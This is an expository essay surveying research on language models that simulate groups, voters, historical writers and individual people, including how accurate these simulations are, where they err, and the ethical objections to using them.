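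Survey respondents also speak for millions of others, as a defender of simulation could point out, but they belong to the group and can give answers the researcher did not expect. The objection is most convincing when answering is a form of taking part, as in a public consultation. It has little force against testing a questionnaire before real people fill it in, which Wang and colleagues accept. They also see a case for simulation when a human study would be unaffordable or would expose people to distressing material.

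### Names, temperature and horoscopes

They tested some partial remedies for such cases. One was to replace the group label with a name, such as Darnell Pierre for a Black man, because online text identifies its author by name more often than by group. For Black men and women, names often moved the answers part of the way toward those of actual group members, though Llama 2 was an exception for Black men. Names helped less for White people. The method can't work for people with impaired vision or non-binary people, because a name doesn't reveal either identity.

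Raising the temperature did not fix the flattening. GPT-4's wording was as varied as people's only at a temperature of 1.4, where it wrote nonsense, and its responses were still less varied than people's by the other three measures.

The third remedy was for researchers who want a wide range of reactions to a product and don't need them to match any group. When asked to speak as a Black woman, GPT-4 began some answers with "Hey sis", and as a White man it began some with "Hey buddy". Wang and colleagues say such prompts essentialize people by treating identity as the source of their opinions. They tried personas based on personality types, political leanings, star signs and random details such as a cat named George. All four models could produce their widest range of answers without demographic labels, and random details worked best for three of them.

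### Pew's digital twins

Giving a model only a label is easy to criticize, and the models in that study are now three years old. Many companies instead build digital twins, models set up to answer as particular real people. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) explains that the usual method is to put detailed information about the person into the prompt, although fine-tuning is also possible.

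In September 2026 the Pew Research Center published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, in which Smith and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt and a profile for each simulated respondent and compared the results with high-quality polls. The simulated respondents estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), a chapter of the same study, reports that they also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

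Exaggerated gaps between groups and near-unanimity within them can have the same cause. If every simulated respondent gives the most likely answer for their group, each group looks unanimous, and a small difference between two groups can become complete disagreement. The same thing happens when a model is trained on only the most common answers. More detailed profiles make the groups smaller but don't prevent this.

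Misportrayal doesn't obviously explain the errors for Black adults. Wang and colleagues did not consistently find it for Black people, though they measured whom the models resembled rather than the size of the errors.

The survey company Verasight has tested similar methods. It writes in its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* that its first simulated samples came within four points of the real overall results on familiar political questions. The average error for subgroups was 10 points, and it could reach 30 for the smallest. The overall error can be smaller because subgroup errors can cancel out. If a model puts support 10 points too high among men and 10 points too low among women, the overall figure is almost correct.

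In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that a system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 lowered the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. In a real poll, the same increase would cut the standard error from about 2.2 points to 0.7. A larger sample averages out chance differences between respondents, but it doesn't remove a mistake that every simulated respondent shares.

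Simulating people one by one and combining their answers may be the wrong approach. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes a comparison with 996 Americans in which simulating individuals with demographic personas produced three times as much error as asking the model for the overall result.

Pew, Verasight and Prolific all depend on human respondents. In *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, Deane (2026) lists having real people answer the center's surveys as a commitment. This dependence is a reason to want tests by others as well, though Wang and colleagues, who have no survey business to protect, reached a similar conclusion.

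### How much does training fix?

Wang and colleagues and Pew both tested prompted models rather than models trained on a group's words or answers. Wang and colleagues say they make no claim about models trained on text linked to its author's identity. Each objection therefore needs to be checked separately against the models in the two previous sections.

Training on forum replies addresses the source of misportrayal. In a forum where only women may answer, w should be close to 1, though not exactly 1, because nobody verifies who is writing. Members are also answering people who asked for a woman's view, so they may mention their gender more than they otherwise would. Outsiders' text can still shape the adapter's answers on subjects the forum never discusses. Tests of the OpinionGPT adapters compared them with survey answers, not with outsiders' imitations, so they don't show whether the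 adapters sound more like members than like outsiders imitating them.

Training a model on survey data can correct the position it takes, but not the reasons it gives. A survey-trained model speaking as a blind person might still remark that it can't see the border. Most of the misportrayal that Wang and colleagues measured was in open-ended answers like this.

Training helps most with flattening. With enough survey data, a model's answers vary roughly as much as people's do, and the Reddit adapters often overstated disagreement. But a model can reproduce the right amount of disagreement and still attribute views to the wrong people. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model can match the overall split among women without showing that Black women and White women differ. Capturing such differences requires data on combinations of traits, which is scarce.

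The uneven errors that Pew found are harder to remove. Training on SubPOP cut the avoidable error by broadly similar proportions for its 22 groups, so a group that starts out badly represented will tend to remain so. Fine-tuning on real people's answers also isn't guaranteed to work, and Verasight lists it among the methods it had difficulty with.

The objection about essentialization still applies after training and may be stronger. An adapter called "women" ties that label to a fixed set of weights, which users cannot rewrite as they could a prompt. Developers could instead train adapters on outlook or behavior, but the data is usually sorted by demographic group.

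The objection to replacing people also still applies, because it never depended on errors in the simulation. A more faithful model makes replacement more tempting. Forum text also can't represent people who don't write online. Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate that 37% of the world's population had never used the internet. A survey can reach some of these people, but it has to ask them directly.

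### Simulated voters in political campaigns

Campaigns have practical reasons to accept these flaws. According to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, writes that rising costs have left some states and localities without reliable polls. Cheap online polls are open to anyone and attract fake respondents, including AI-enabled bots. A candidate for local office may therefore be choosing between a simulation, a guess and a poll that includes some AI-generated answers.

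Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, worked out with colleagues when a political party might reasonably use a simulated focus group. He told Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that parties shouldn't use one to learn how voters understand politics, because a simulation lacks the silences and embarrassment of a real discussion. Whether they should use one to test a message depends, in his view, on how much damage a mistake would do and how closely the simulation matches real voters. He accepts it for internal brainstorming but not for deciding to enter an alliance. He prefers a simulated population with realistic statistics to simulated twins of real individuals, which raise legal problems and need more computing power.

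In *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) tested simulated voters against the results of the November 2026 midterms. They simulated 1,000 voters in each of 14 states, matched them to the 2024 election results and to Pew's figures on party identification, and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol estimate each voter's chance of voting for either party. They froze the forecasts five weeks before the election, so the model could not have had access to the results.

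| | Simulated voters | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The polls were slightly more accurate than the simulation. Nearly half of the simulation's squared error came from its overall lean. Without the lean, the typical errors would have been about 6 points for the simulation and 5 for the polls. This is a respectable result for a method that conducted no interviews of its own, although it relied on past votes and Pew's interviews.

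The simulated voters understated the differences between groups, the opposite of what Pew found. This may be because Morris and colleagues recorded probabilities instead of making each voter pick one answer. Every group moves toward the middle if the model gives probabilities close to even, but the groups move further apart if it always picks the likelier answer.

The largest errors were for young people, independents and people who did not vote in 2024. Campaigns spend much of their effort on such voters because strong partisans have already decided. The 12.8-point error on less familiar questions is a similar problem, since a campaign testing a new message asks something no poll has asked before. Errors about loyal groups can also hurt a campaign. Futurism describes a test in which GPT-4o-mini overstated Black voters' disapproval of Trump by 15 points. A Democratic campaign that believed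 the figure might stop trying to win over voters it was about to lose.

Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, raised a different worry with Karpas. Politicians help decide which subjects the public thinks about. If they learn what the public wants from a simulation and repeat it in speeches, voters will hear an artificial opinion presented as their own. She grants that human focus groups never captured the public perfectly either, but a voter in one can tell the campaign that it is asking about the wrong thing.

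## Models trained on texts from the past

Most of what historians know about the opinions of people who lived before regular opinion polls began in the 1930s comes from surviving texts. Some researchers now train language models on such texts alone so that they can ask the models new questions. They usually pre-train the models from random weights to keep modern knowledge out. Historians cannot compare the models' answers with poll responses from the period, as pollsters can compare simulated voters with real ones.

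### Why later knowledge gets through

An anachronism is a fact, word or attitude in a model's answer that comes from after the period the model is supposed to represent. A prompt such as "answer as a writer in 1913" doesn't change the model's weights, so they still contain what it learned from later texts. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare a modern model to a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938, who can't forget that the Second World War followed.

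Naming a year in a prompt probably has the same weakness as naming a group, which Wang and colleagues studied. Much of the text about 1913 comes from later writers who knew that war followed, so naming the year leads the model to draw on outsiders' accounts of the period.

Telling the model not to mention later events doesn't solve this. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, cite evidence that such instructions are least reliable when the later knowledge bears on the question only indirectly. For example, a model playing a banker in 1913 might advise against buying Austrian railway shares without mentioning the war. *TimeCapsule* (2026) points out that a modern model must suppress its knowledge of airplanes to play a Victorian, while a model trained only on Victorian text has no such knowledge to suppress. "Knowledge" here means patterns in text.

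### Prompting, fine-tuning and starting from scratch

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, compared the three methods. They had models continue passages from books first published between 1905 and 1914. They trained a separate program to estimate when each continuation was written, because people are bad at dating short passages. They then measured how far the distribution of estimated dates differed from that for real passages, with 0 meaning the two were identical.

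| Method | Model | Difference from real passages |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with one example | GPT-4o | 0.310 |
| Prompt with 20 examples | GPT-4o | 0.350 |
| Pre-training on books from 1880 to 1914 | GPT-1914 | 0.006 |
| Fine-tuning on about 2,000 period passages | GPT-4o-mini | 0.002 |

Most of the text produced by prompting sounded like the twenty-first century, and extra examples didn't help. Fine-tuning seemed to solve the problem, and the fine-tuned model did slightly better than GPT-1914, a small model with 774 million weights. But a program that only estimates a text's date can rely on coarse features of style and miss an anachronistic idea.

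For a harder test, Underwood and colleagues chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One attributed beriberi, which is caused by poor nutrition, to a fungus. Another described a colorful sunrise on the moon, since nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on questions and answers based on these passages, then tested it on held-out questions.

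Three experts first judged the answers one at a time. They found 80% of the fine-tuned model's answers plausible for 1914, compared with 64% for GPT-4o and 48% for the ordinary GPT-4o-mini. They also found the task very hard, partly because they had to decide how ethnocentric an answer should be to pass for 1914. A new group of experts then tried to pick the one real passage from four answers to each question. They chose it 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time.

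Of the 128 times the experts chose either the real passage or the fine-tuned one, they chose the real one 83 times (65%). If the two had been indistinguishable, they would have chosen each about equally often. So fine-tuning, which cost $29.50, gets fairly close, but experts notice differences when they have a real text to compare.

Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that reliable simulation may require pre-training on period text. Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, likewise found that models trained from scratch separated historical periods better than a fine-tuned modern model. But GPT-1914 wrote less coherently than the modern models and was not included in the test with human readers, so we don't know whether it would have fooled them. Pre-training also prevents anachronism only if the corpus contains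 no text from after its cutoff date.

### TypewriterLM and the 1913 cutoff

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) pre-trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Digitized books from Harvard's libraries make up 97.7% of the corpus. The rest includes British Library books, parliamentary debates, scientific papers and trial records.

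The researchers selected documents by date and removed text added later, such as library stamps, donors' names and web addresses. They also built the model's token vocabulary from this corpus alone.

Luo and colleagues also had to train the base model to answer questions. The usual training examples come from modern people or modern models and would bring modern language back in. They therefore took answers from passages written before the cutoff, and a program rejected any answer with words from elsewhere. If V(p) is the set of words in passage p, and A is a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou", every word of the answer had to belong to

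V(p) ∪ A

Numbers had to appear in the passage too. The program allowed some changes to word endings and corrections of scanning errors.

Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them. Luo and colleagues then trained a LoRA adapter on these question-answer pairs so that TypewriterLM could write questions itself. This produced 287,860 more pairs after a language model filtered them. The rule stops modern models from adding new vocabulary to the answers, but they still influence which answers TypewriterLM learns from.

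### What it knows and what it should not know

To check the cutoff, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia timelines. They first measured how surprising TypewriterLM found each event:

surprise = −log₂ p(description and year) / length in bytes

Surprise is measured here as the penalty from next-word training, adjusted for length. The base model's surprise averaged 1.235 for events up to its cutoff and 1.604 for later ones. For Llama 3.1, a modern model, surprise at the later events stayed roughly flat.

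They also asked the model whether it knew of each of 1,744 events, all of which Google's Gemini could date and describe correctly, and when it happened. An answer counted only if it gave the right year and at least one correct fact that wasn't in the question. The version trained on the larger set of questions and answers passed for 6.2% of events before the cutoff and for one of the 1,168 later events (0.1%). If its corpus had covered later events as thoroughly as earlier ones, we would expect it to recall about 72 of them.

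The corpus therefore can't contain much modern text, but the test would easily miss a few stray modern volumes, because a model that recalls only one in 16 of the events it should will rarely recall something that appeared in its training text only once or twice.

Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to series that the library had dated by their first year. A series on American mineral resources started in 1882, but a later volume mentioned the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918. An earlier version of TypewriterLM described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of a congressional journal that began in 1789.

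*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model trained on classical Chinese books, most of them undated. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines, which put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. After Liu rebuilt the corpus, the new model's surprise was clearly higher for events after 1840 than for earlier ones. But compared with a modern model's, its surprise rose gradually from the 1770s onward instead of jumping at 1840. The court chronicles in the corpus end in 1820, and when Liu trained a smaller version on later court records as well, its surprise at events from the 1820s on was lower. The rebuilt corpus still contained at least four books that seem to date from after 1840 and more than 2,700 notes by a 1924 editor, and no test of the model revealed them. A rise in surprise therefore reflects which sources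 are missing from the training data, and doesn't prove that the data contains nothing later.

### Talkie, a larger model with a later cutoff

Talkie is nearly twice as large as TypewriterLM and was trained on almost five times as much text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports that it has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931, including newspapers, patents and court decisions. Levine and his colleagues chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to then are out of copyright in the United States. On the event test, Talkie's conversational version recalled 34.5% of the events before its cutoff.

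Levine and colleagues also trained a model with the same design on modern web text. Talkie did worse than this model on standard tests, though leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Poorly scanned text probably explains part of the rest. In a separate experiment, text from ordinary scanning software was only 30% as useful for training as text that people had transcribed, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer scanning software makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts.

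A program filtered anachronistic documents out of Talkie's training data, but the model can still produce some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. In Luo and colleagues' test of 1,025 later events, however, it passed for none under the strict rule and only about nine under a looser rule that ignored the year.

Talkie's conversational training also introduces more modern influence than TypewriterLM's does. Levine and colleagues began with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and guides to letter writing. They then had Claude rate Talkie's replies, trained Talkie toward the ones Claude preferred, and finished with conversations between the two models. They acknowledge that this makes Talkie's behavior anachronistic, and a smaller version wrote in listicles after the training.

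### The Chronologic benchmark

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930, with 866 questions based on 187 texts. The researchers avoided famous authors so that models were less likely to have memorized the answers.

Each question comes with a context. One asks how the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu might have described, in 1922, the British official Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education in India. Basu wrote that Indians themselves had led the effort. One wrong option, which credits Macaulay, comes from a colonial government report of 1882. Both answers belong to the period, so the model has to match the viewpoint as well as the date.

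For models that reveal their probabilities, one of the benchmark's two scoring methods checks whether the model gives the real answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. Talkie's base version did best on this measure. The fairest comparison is with its modern twin, because the two differ mainly in their training text. On questions with missing text, Talkie picked the right answer 39.5% of the time and the twin 18.2%. On questions that call for a short passage to suit a given context, the figures were 24.9% and 13.6%.

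In the other method, models write their own answers. Claude compares the content with real and wrong answers, and other programs judge the style.

| Model | Supplying missing text | Writing new passages | Knowledge and inference | Years too modern in style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, conversational | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 79.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 27.5 |
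| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 6.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4.0 |

Here the order reverses, and the newest modern models win easily. Their large lead on missing text reflects Talkie's trouble following instructions more than its grasp of the period. Writing new passages is closer to what a historical chatbot would do. Real passages average 90 on that scale, and the researchers estimate that each ten-point lead makes a reader about 5 percentage points more likely to prefer the higher-scoring model's answer. By that estimate, readers would choose GPT-6 Astra's passage over Talkie's about 69% of the time.

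Modern models can still be recognized by their exaggerations. Their characters say "thee" and "thou" where people of the time would not have, and their female characters may be far too pious. This is another case of misportrayal, in which the models portray people of the past as present-day outsiders imagine them.

But when Underwood and colleagues showed reasoning models a real answer next to one of the models' own failed answers, the models picked the real one 71% to 84% of the time. The researchers suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may be modern models that criticize their own drafts, rather than models trained only on texts from the past. This is quite a change from the 2025 paper, though a convincing chatbot is easier to make than a research tool whose probabilities reflect how people actually wrote.

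### Ignorance of the future and the views of the time

A model can lack information from after its period without expressing the views of that period. One trained only on railway timetables from 1913 would have no information about the First World War, but it also couldn't express the period's views on women's suffrage. GPT-6 Astra has information about both world wars and can still write a passage that sounds like 1884. The tests described so far do not measure these two properties equally.

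| Test | Does the model lack later knowledge? | Does it give the views of the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Program that estimates dates | Hardly tested, since style is enough to pass | Hardly tested |
| Experts picking the real passage | Partly | Partly, mixed with style and facts |
| Surprise at events | Partly, depending on the sources | Not tested |
| Recall of events | Yes, for facts it can state | Not tested |
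| Chronologic, probability of real answers | Not directly | Yes, for people who published |
| Chronologic, written answers | Only in 62 questions a model should decline | Yes, for people who published |

None of these tests was designed to detect later values in a model that is supposed to lack them, and Luo and colleagues admit that theirs would miss them. Training Talkie to give replies that Claude rates highly could make it more tolerant than its sources without teaching it any later facts. TypewriterLM's vocabulary rule wouldn't keep later values out. If the modern judge gave bigoted passages low ratings, it could leave them out, and every remaining word would still predate the cutoff.

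A cutoff also doesn't tie a model to one date. Benjamin Breen, a historian who tried Talkie before its release, asked it 100 times what year it was. He reports in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* that the median answer was about 1860. One reply gave James Buchanan as the current US president and Lincoln as his expected successor. Talkie's answers on marriage or empire may therefore blend the conflicting views of several generations.

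### Whose past?

Any corpus contains only a selection of a group's writing, but publishers, libraries and scanning projects have further narrowed what a historical corpus can include. TypewriterLM's main source leans toward books published in the United States. Trial records, among the few documents that preserve the speech of people who never published, supply 0.07% of its tokens. When Breen asked Talkie about its age, job and home, it usually described a man, often in London, with an occupation such as physician, journalist or "gentleman".

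Göttlich and colleagues, who trained the Ranke-4B family of historical models, cite Ahmad's warning that such models can reproduce colonial hierarchies, because what survives and gets digitized depends on who held power. The Chronologic team sought out books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man and books published in cities such as Bombay and Dublin, but they write that their benchmark still mostly reflects the experience of elites. They say a model of people picked at random from the streets in 1850 would need a different test, which would be very hard to build.

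These models also repeat the prejudices of their sources. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918. Given the opening "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model produced a stock antisemitic figure, a Jewish tavern keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger model imitated a population study and invented its numbers, giving 700,000 foreign Jews at one point in the text and 82,000 in the entire province a few lines away. Given an opening that did not mention Jews, "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote a birth notice.

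These are single samples, so they can't show how often such text appears. The wording of the hostile prompt also matters, since people who wrote about "the Jewish question" were presumably often not Jewish. The model may accurately reproduce that kind of newspaper column and still provide little evidence of how Jews and their neighbors lived together.

The Polish team refuses to suppress such output because doing so would make the models less useful for historical research. Luo and colleagues plan to add warnings and guardrails to future releases. Both positions are reasonable, but training guardrails into the weights would leak modern values into the models. A separate filter would avoid this because researchers could switch it off.

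### From texts to minds

The case for these models is that they allow experiments that archives do not. Underwood and colleagues suggest that historians could study whether the "New Woman" novels changed early twentieth-century attitudes toward marriage by training models with and without those books and comparing the answers. Researchers could also measure the probability a model assigns to advice from a 1910 conduct book for different years, countries and kinds of writing. Göttlich and colleagues hope to extend measures of public attitudes back to times before polling, and to study how people reasoned when they didn't know what would happen next.

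In *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, Thierry Poibeau objects that the models capture the structure of surviving archives, not past minds or populations. He distinguishes claims about texts, about public discourse and about whole populations. For example, a model might support the claim that books of 1910 often linked divorce with ruin, and perhaps that this was a common theme in public debate. It can't show that most people believed it, because many people's opinions never reached print. I don't think a larger model would help, since those opinions aren't in the corpus.

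 It would take other evidence, such as diaries, court testimony or letters from people who never published, and even those survive unevenly.

People easily draw conclusions about the past from what a model trained on old texts says. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people talk with either Talkie, which is such a model, or GPT-5.5, and predict its answers on contested subjects, most of them adapted from old polls. Talkie's reference answer on interracial marriage was that it is "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage." Before and after this task, participants rated how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who talked with Talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who talked with GPT-5.5.

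Participants in the study by Yakura and colleagues lowered their opinion of a whole generation after seeing Talkie's answers to four main questions, each reduced to one selected reply, and chatting with it briefly. The researchers present this as a way to correct the common illusion that people used to be more moral. But no survey from the 1920s can show whether the lower rating is more accurate, and the participants knew which kind of model they were talking to. The researchers also warn against treating Talkie as a person from 1930.

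## Models trained on one person's writing

Unlike the people from 1913 whom a historical model represents, a living author can say whether a model represents them correctly. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, then put the same ten questions to the model and to Dennett. Strasser told Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher* that one reason for choosing Dennett rather than, say, Kant was that he could answer the questions himself.

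### Dennett against four machine answers

The corpus contained 15 books and 269 articles, about 3 million tokens. The questions covered subjects such as free will and whether a robot could have beliefs. For each question, the researchers collected four answers from the model, choosing them by length rather than quality, apart from two exclusions. Readers then saw these four answers alongside the human one and tried to pick the human answer, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

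| Readers | Number of people | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% |
| Readers of philosophy blogs | 302 | 48% |
| Ordinary research participants | 98 | Near 20% |

The researchers had expected the experts to get 80% right. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the machine answers more often than Dennett's.

The 51% makes the model look somewhat better than it was, because the experts had to pick Dennett's answer out of five. If readers find his answer 4.2 times as convincing as each machine answer and choose in proportion, they pick it 4.2 / (4.2 + 4) = 51% of the time. Against a single machine answer, they would pick it 4.2 / 5.2 = 81% of the time. So the experts could usually tell the difference, but not reliably.

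Schwitzgebel and colleagues stress that this was not a Turing test, in which a judge can question the machine and follow up on its replies. Their readers saw one short answer per question, and an expert who could press the model on a weak point would probably have done better. The researchers also point out answers that were unlike Dennett. Dennett told Vice that most of the machine answers were pretty good, that a few were nonsense or got his views wrong, and that he would accept some of the best as they stood.

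That last judgment comes closer to measuring fidelity to one person, because readers were judging whether an answer sounded like Dennett's, and only he could say whether he agreed with it. A direct test would have asked him whether each of the 40 machine answers stated his views correctly.

### What a life's work leaves out

Three million tokens is very little data for training a language model, even though it is a lot for one person to write. TypewriterLM's corpus of old books is 18,000 times as large. A single author's corpus is therefore only enough to adapt an existing model, which has to supply everything the author never discussed. GPT-3's original training data presumably also included a good deal by and about Dennett, an advantage that a model of an unknown person wouldn't have.

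A corpus of one person's writing mixes views from different periods of the author's life, and training takes no account of which passages she would still defend. If 85% of her passages on a subject defend a position she later gave up, a perfectly trained model will defend it in about 85% of its answers on that subject, even though she would never defend it now.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues saw this in the Dennett model. One of its answers placed Dennett's 2003 book *Freedom Evolves* at the wrong point in his career. Dennett's own answer to the question about robots showed a change of emphasis. He had long argued that it can be right to ascribe beliefs to a chess computer if this helps predict its moves, but in the experiment he replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they aren't autonomous agents. A model trained on his collected works would tend toward the older position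 because it fills far more pages. Labeling each training passage with its year might help, but it would leave little text for any one period.

When asked a question the author never addressed, the model still writes a fluent paragraph in the author's style. The content comes from whatever the original model associates with people who write that way. The answer may be right, since a person's opinions are somewhat consistent with each other, but readers can't tell from the paragraph whether it is based on anything the author wrote. The ten questions covered subjects Dennett had written about, so the experts' scores are weak evidence of how well the model answers questions on other subjects.

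### Thirty authors and their imitators

A more recent experiment tested style on a larger scale. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each passage. They then trained each copy to turn the descriptions back into the author's text.

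The human excerpts came from 28 writers in leading American graduate writing programs, who imitated the same authors in up to 450 words. These writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and machine excerpts without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. The table shows how often the two groups preferred the machine's version. The figures for prompting are calculated from the published odds ratios.

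| Readers | Judging | Model prompted with examples | Model fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Quality of writing | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Quality of writing | 57% | 70% |

The trained writers preferred the style of the machine's excerpts by a little under three to one. The published odds ratio is higher, at 8.16, because it divides the odds of choosing the machine's excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. In a choice between two texts, the second figure is the inverse of the first, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, and (0.74 / 0.26)² is about 8.1. The two columns aren't perfectly matched, because the prompted excerpts came from three models and covered 50 authors.

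Even so, fine-tuning improved the imitations, at a median cost of $81 per author. It also made them harder to detect as machine-written. A detection program flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

The amount of text an author had made almost no difference to the quality of the imitation. The corpora ranged from roughly 0.9 to 11 million tokens, with a median close to Dennett's 3 million, judging by the costs and the stated price of $25 per million tokens. The experiment did not test the few thousand words that most people could supply.

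This test measured only style, because every writer, human or machine, received a detailed description of what the excerpt should contain and so could not get the author's views wrong. Readers also chose between two imitations, whereas Dennett's readers had to tell imitations from his own work.

### One adapter per user

Researchers often adapt a model to ordinary users by training one LoRA adapter for each user. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) points out a drawback of this method, which is that every user needs a separate training run.

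*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) describes a well-known method called OPPU, which uses one adapter for all of a user's questions. It also explores correcting the model's internal activity as an alternative.

*From Retrieval to Weights* (2026), which trains small models on individuals' texts, cites evidence that a model trained with a LoRA adapter learns less new material than with full fine-tuning, but its existing behavior changes less. The paper adds that continued training on a narrow corpus alone is a known cause of lost abilities, including instruction following.

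This method is well suited to style. *Small Is Enough* (2026) presents a system that restores a user's own way of writing to text an AI has edited. Each training example pairs an AI version with the user's original, and training penalizes errors only on the user's words. Penalizing errors on the AI version as well would teach the adapter the style it is supposed to remove. As with the 30 authors, the adapter supplies the style, and the content comes from elsewhere.

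### Twins built from interviews

To predict a person's opinions, interviewing them about their life may work better than collecting their old emails. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI voice interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The questions ranged from their childhoods to their experiences with the police. The transcripts average 6,491 words, roughly 1/350 the length of Dennett's corpus.

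The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers put a participant's transcript into the prompt, without changing any weights, and have the model answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey as that person. Participants retook the survey two weeks later, because people don't always give the same answers twice. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model chose the person's original answer. The last column rescales each method's accuracy so that 0% equals always giving the sample's most common answer and 100% equals matching people's own consistency.

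| What the model has to go on | Accuracy | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, always the most common answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographic traits | 60.4% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The same, with a fine-tuned open model | 75.2% | 79% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A demographic prompt gave almost no information about the individual, while an interview closed half the gap. The fine-tuned model, Qwen3.5-27B, did best, but Park and colleagues trained one shared adapter rather than one for each person. They trained it on other participants' interviews and answers to the same questions, so the result can't show how much training would help on a question nobody had answered yet.

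The interviews helped because of their content, and their wording mattered little. When the researchers replaced each transcript with a bullet-point summary, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. When they randomly removed 80% of the transcript, accuracy was still 67.1%. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring it for another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. If an adapter were trained to copy someone's style, much of its training would go toward wording, which contributes least here.

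Interviews did not help predict what people did with real money. In five economic games, the average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.29 with interviews and surveys, 0.27 with demographics alone, and 0.28 when guessing the sample's average for everyone. After collecting the data, three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of this kind.

### The person or the type?

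Pew compared its simulated respondents with poll totals, but a digital twin has to match one particular person. A good average score doesn't prove that it does. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites results for twins of 2,058 Americans that matched people's answers 0.88 times as well as the people matched their own. That is less impressive than it sounds, because always giving the most common answer in the interview study would score 59.3 / 79.5, or 0.75, on the same kind of scale.

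*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* tested digital twins on questions unlike those in their profiles. Accuracy was 0.748 with all the data about a person, 0.746 with demographics only and 0.629 for random answers, so the data beyond demographics made almost no difference. The twins may mostly have been applying stereotypes.

Park and colleagues checked for the same failure by also simulating a person about whom the model knew nothing. Twins built from demographics matched this generic person on 75% of questions and the real person on 61%. Twins built from interviews and surveys matched the generic person on 64% and the real one on 73%. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because the interviews covered many of the subjects that the survey later asked about. Park and colleagues say it would not be worth interviewing someone about fashion to predict their exercise habits. Like the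 Dennett model, a twin is most trustworthy on subjects close to those the real person has already talked about.

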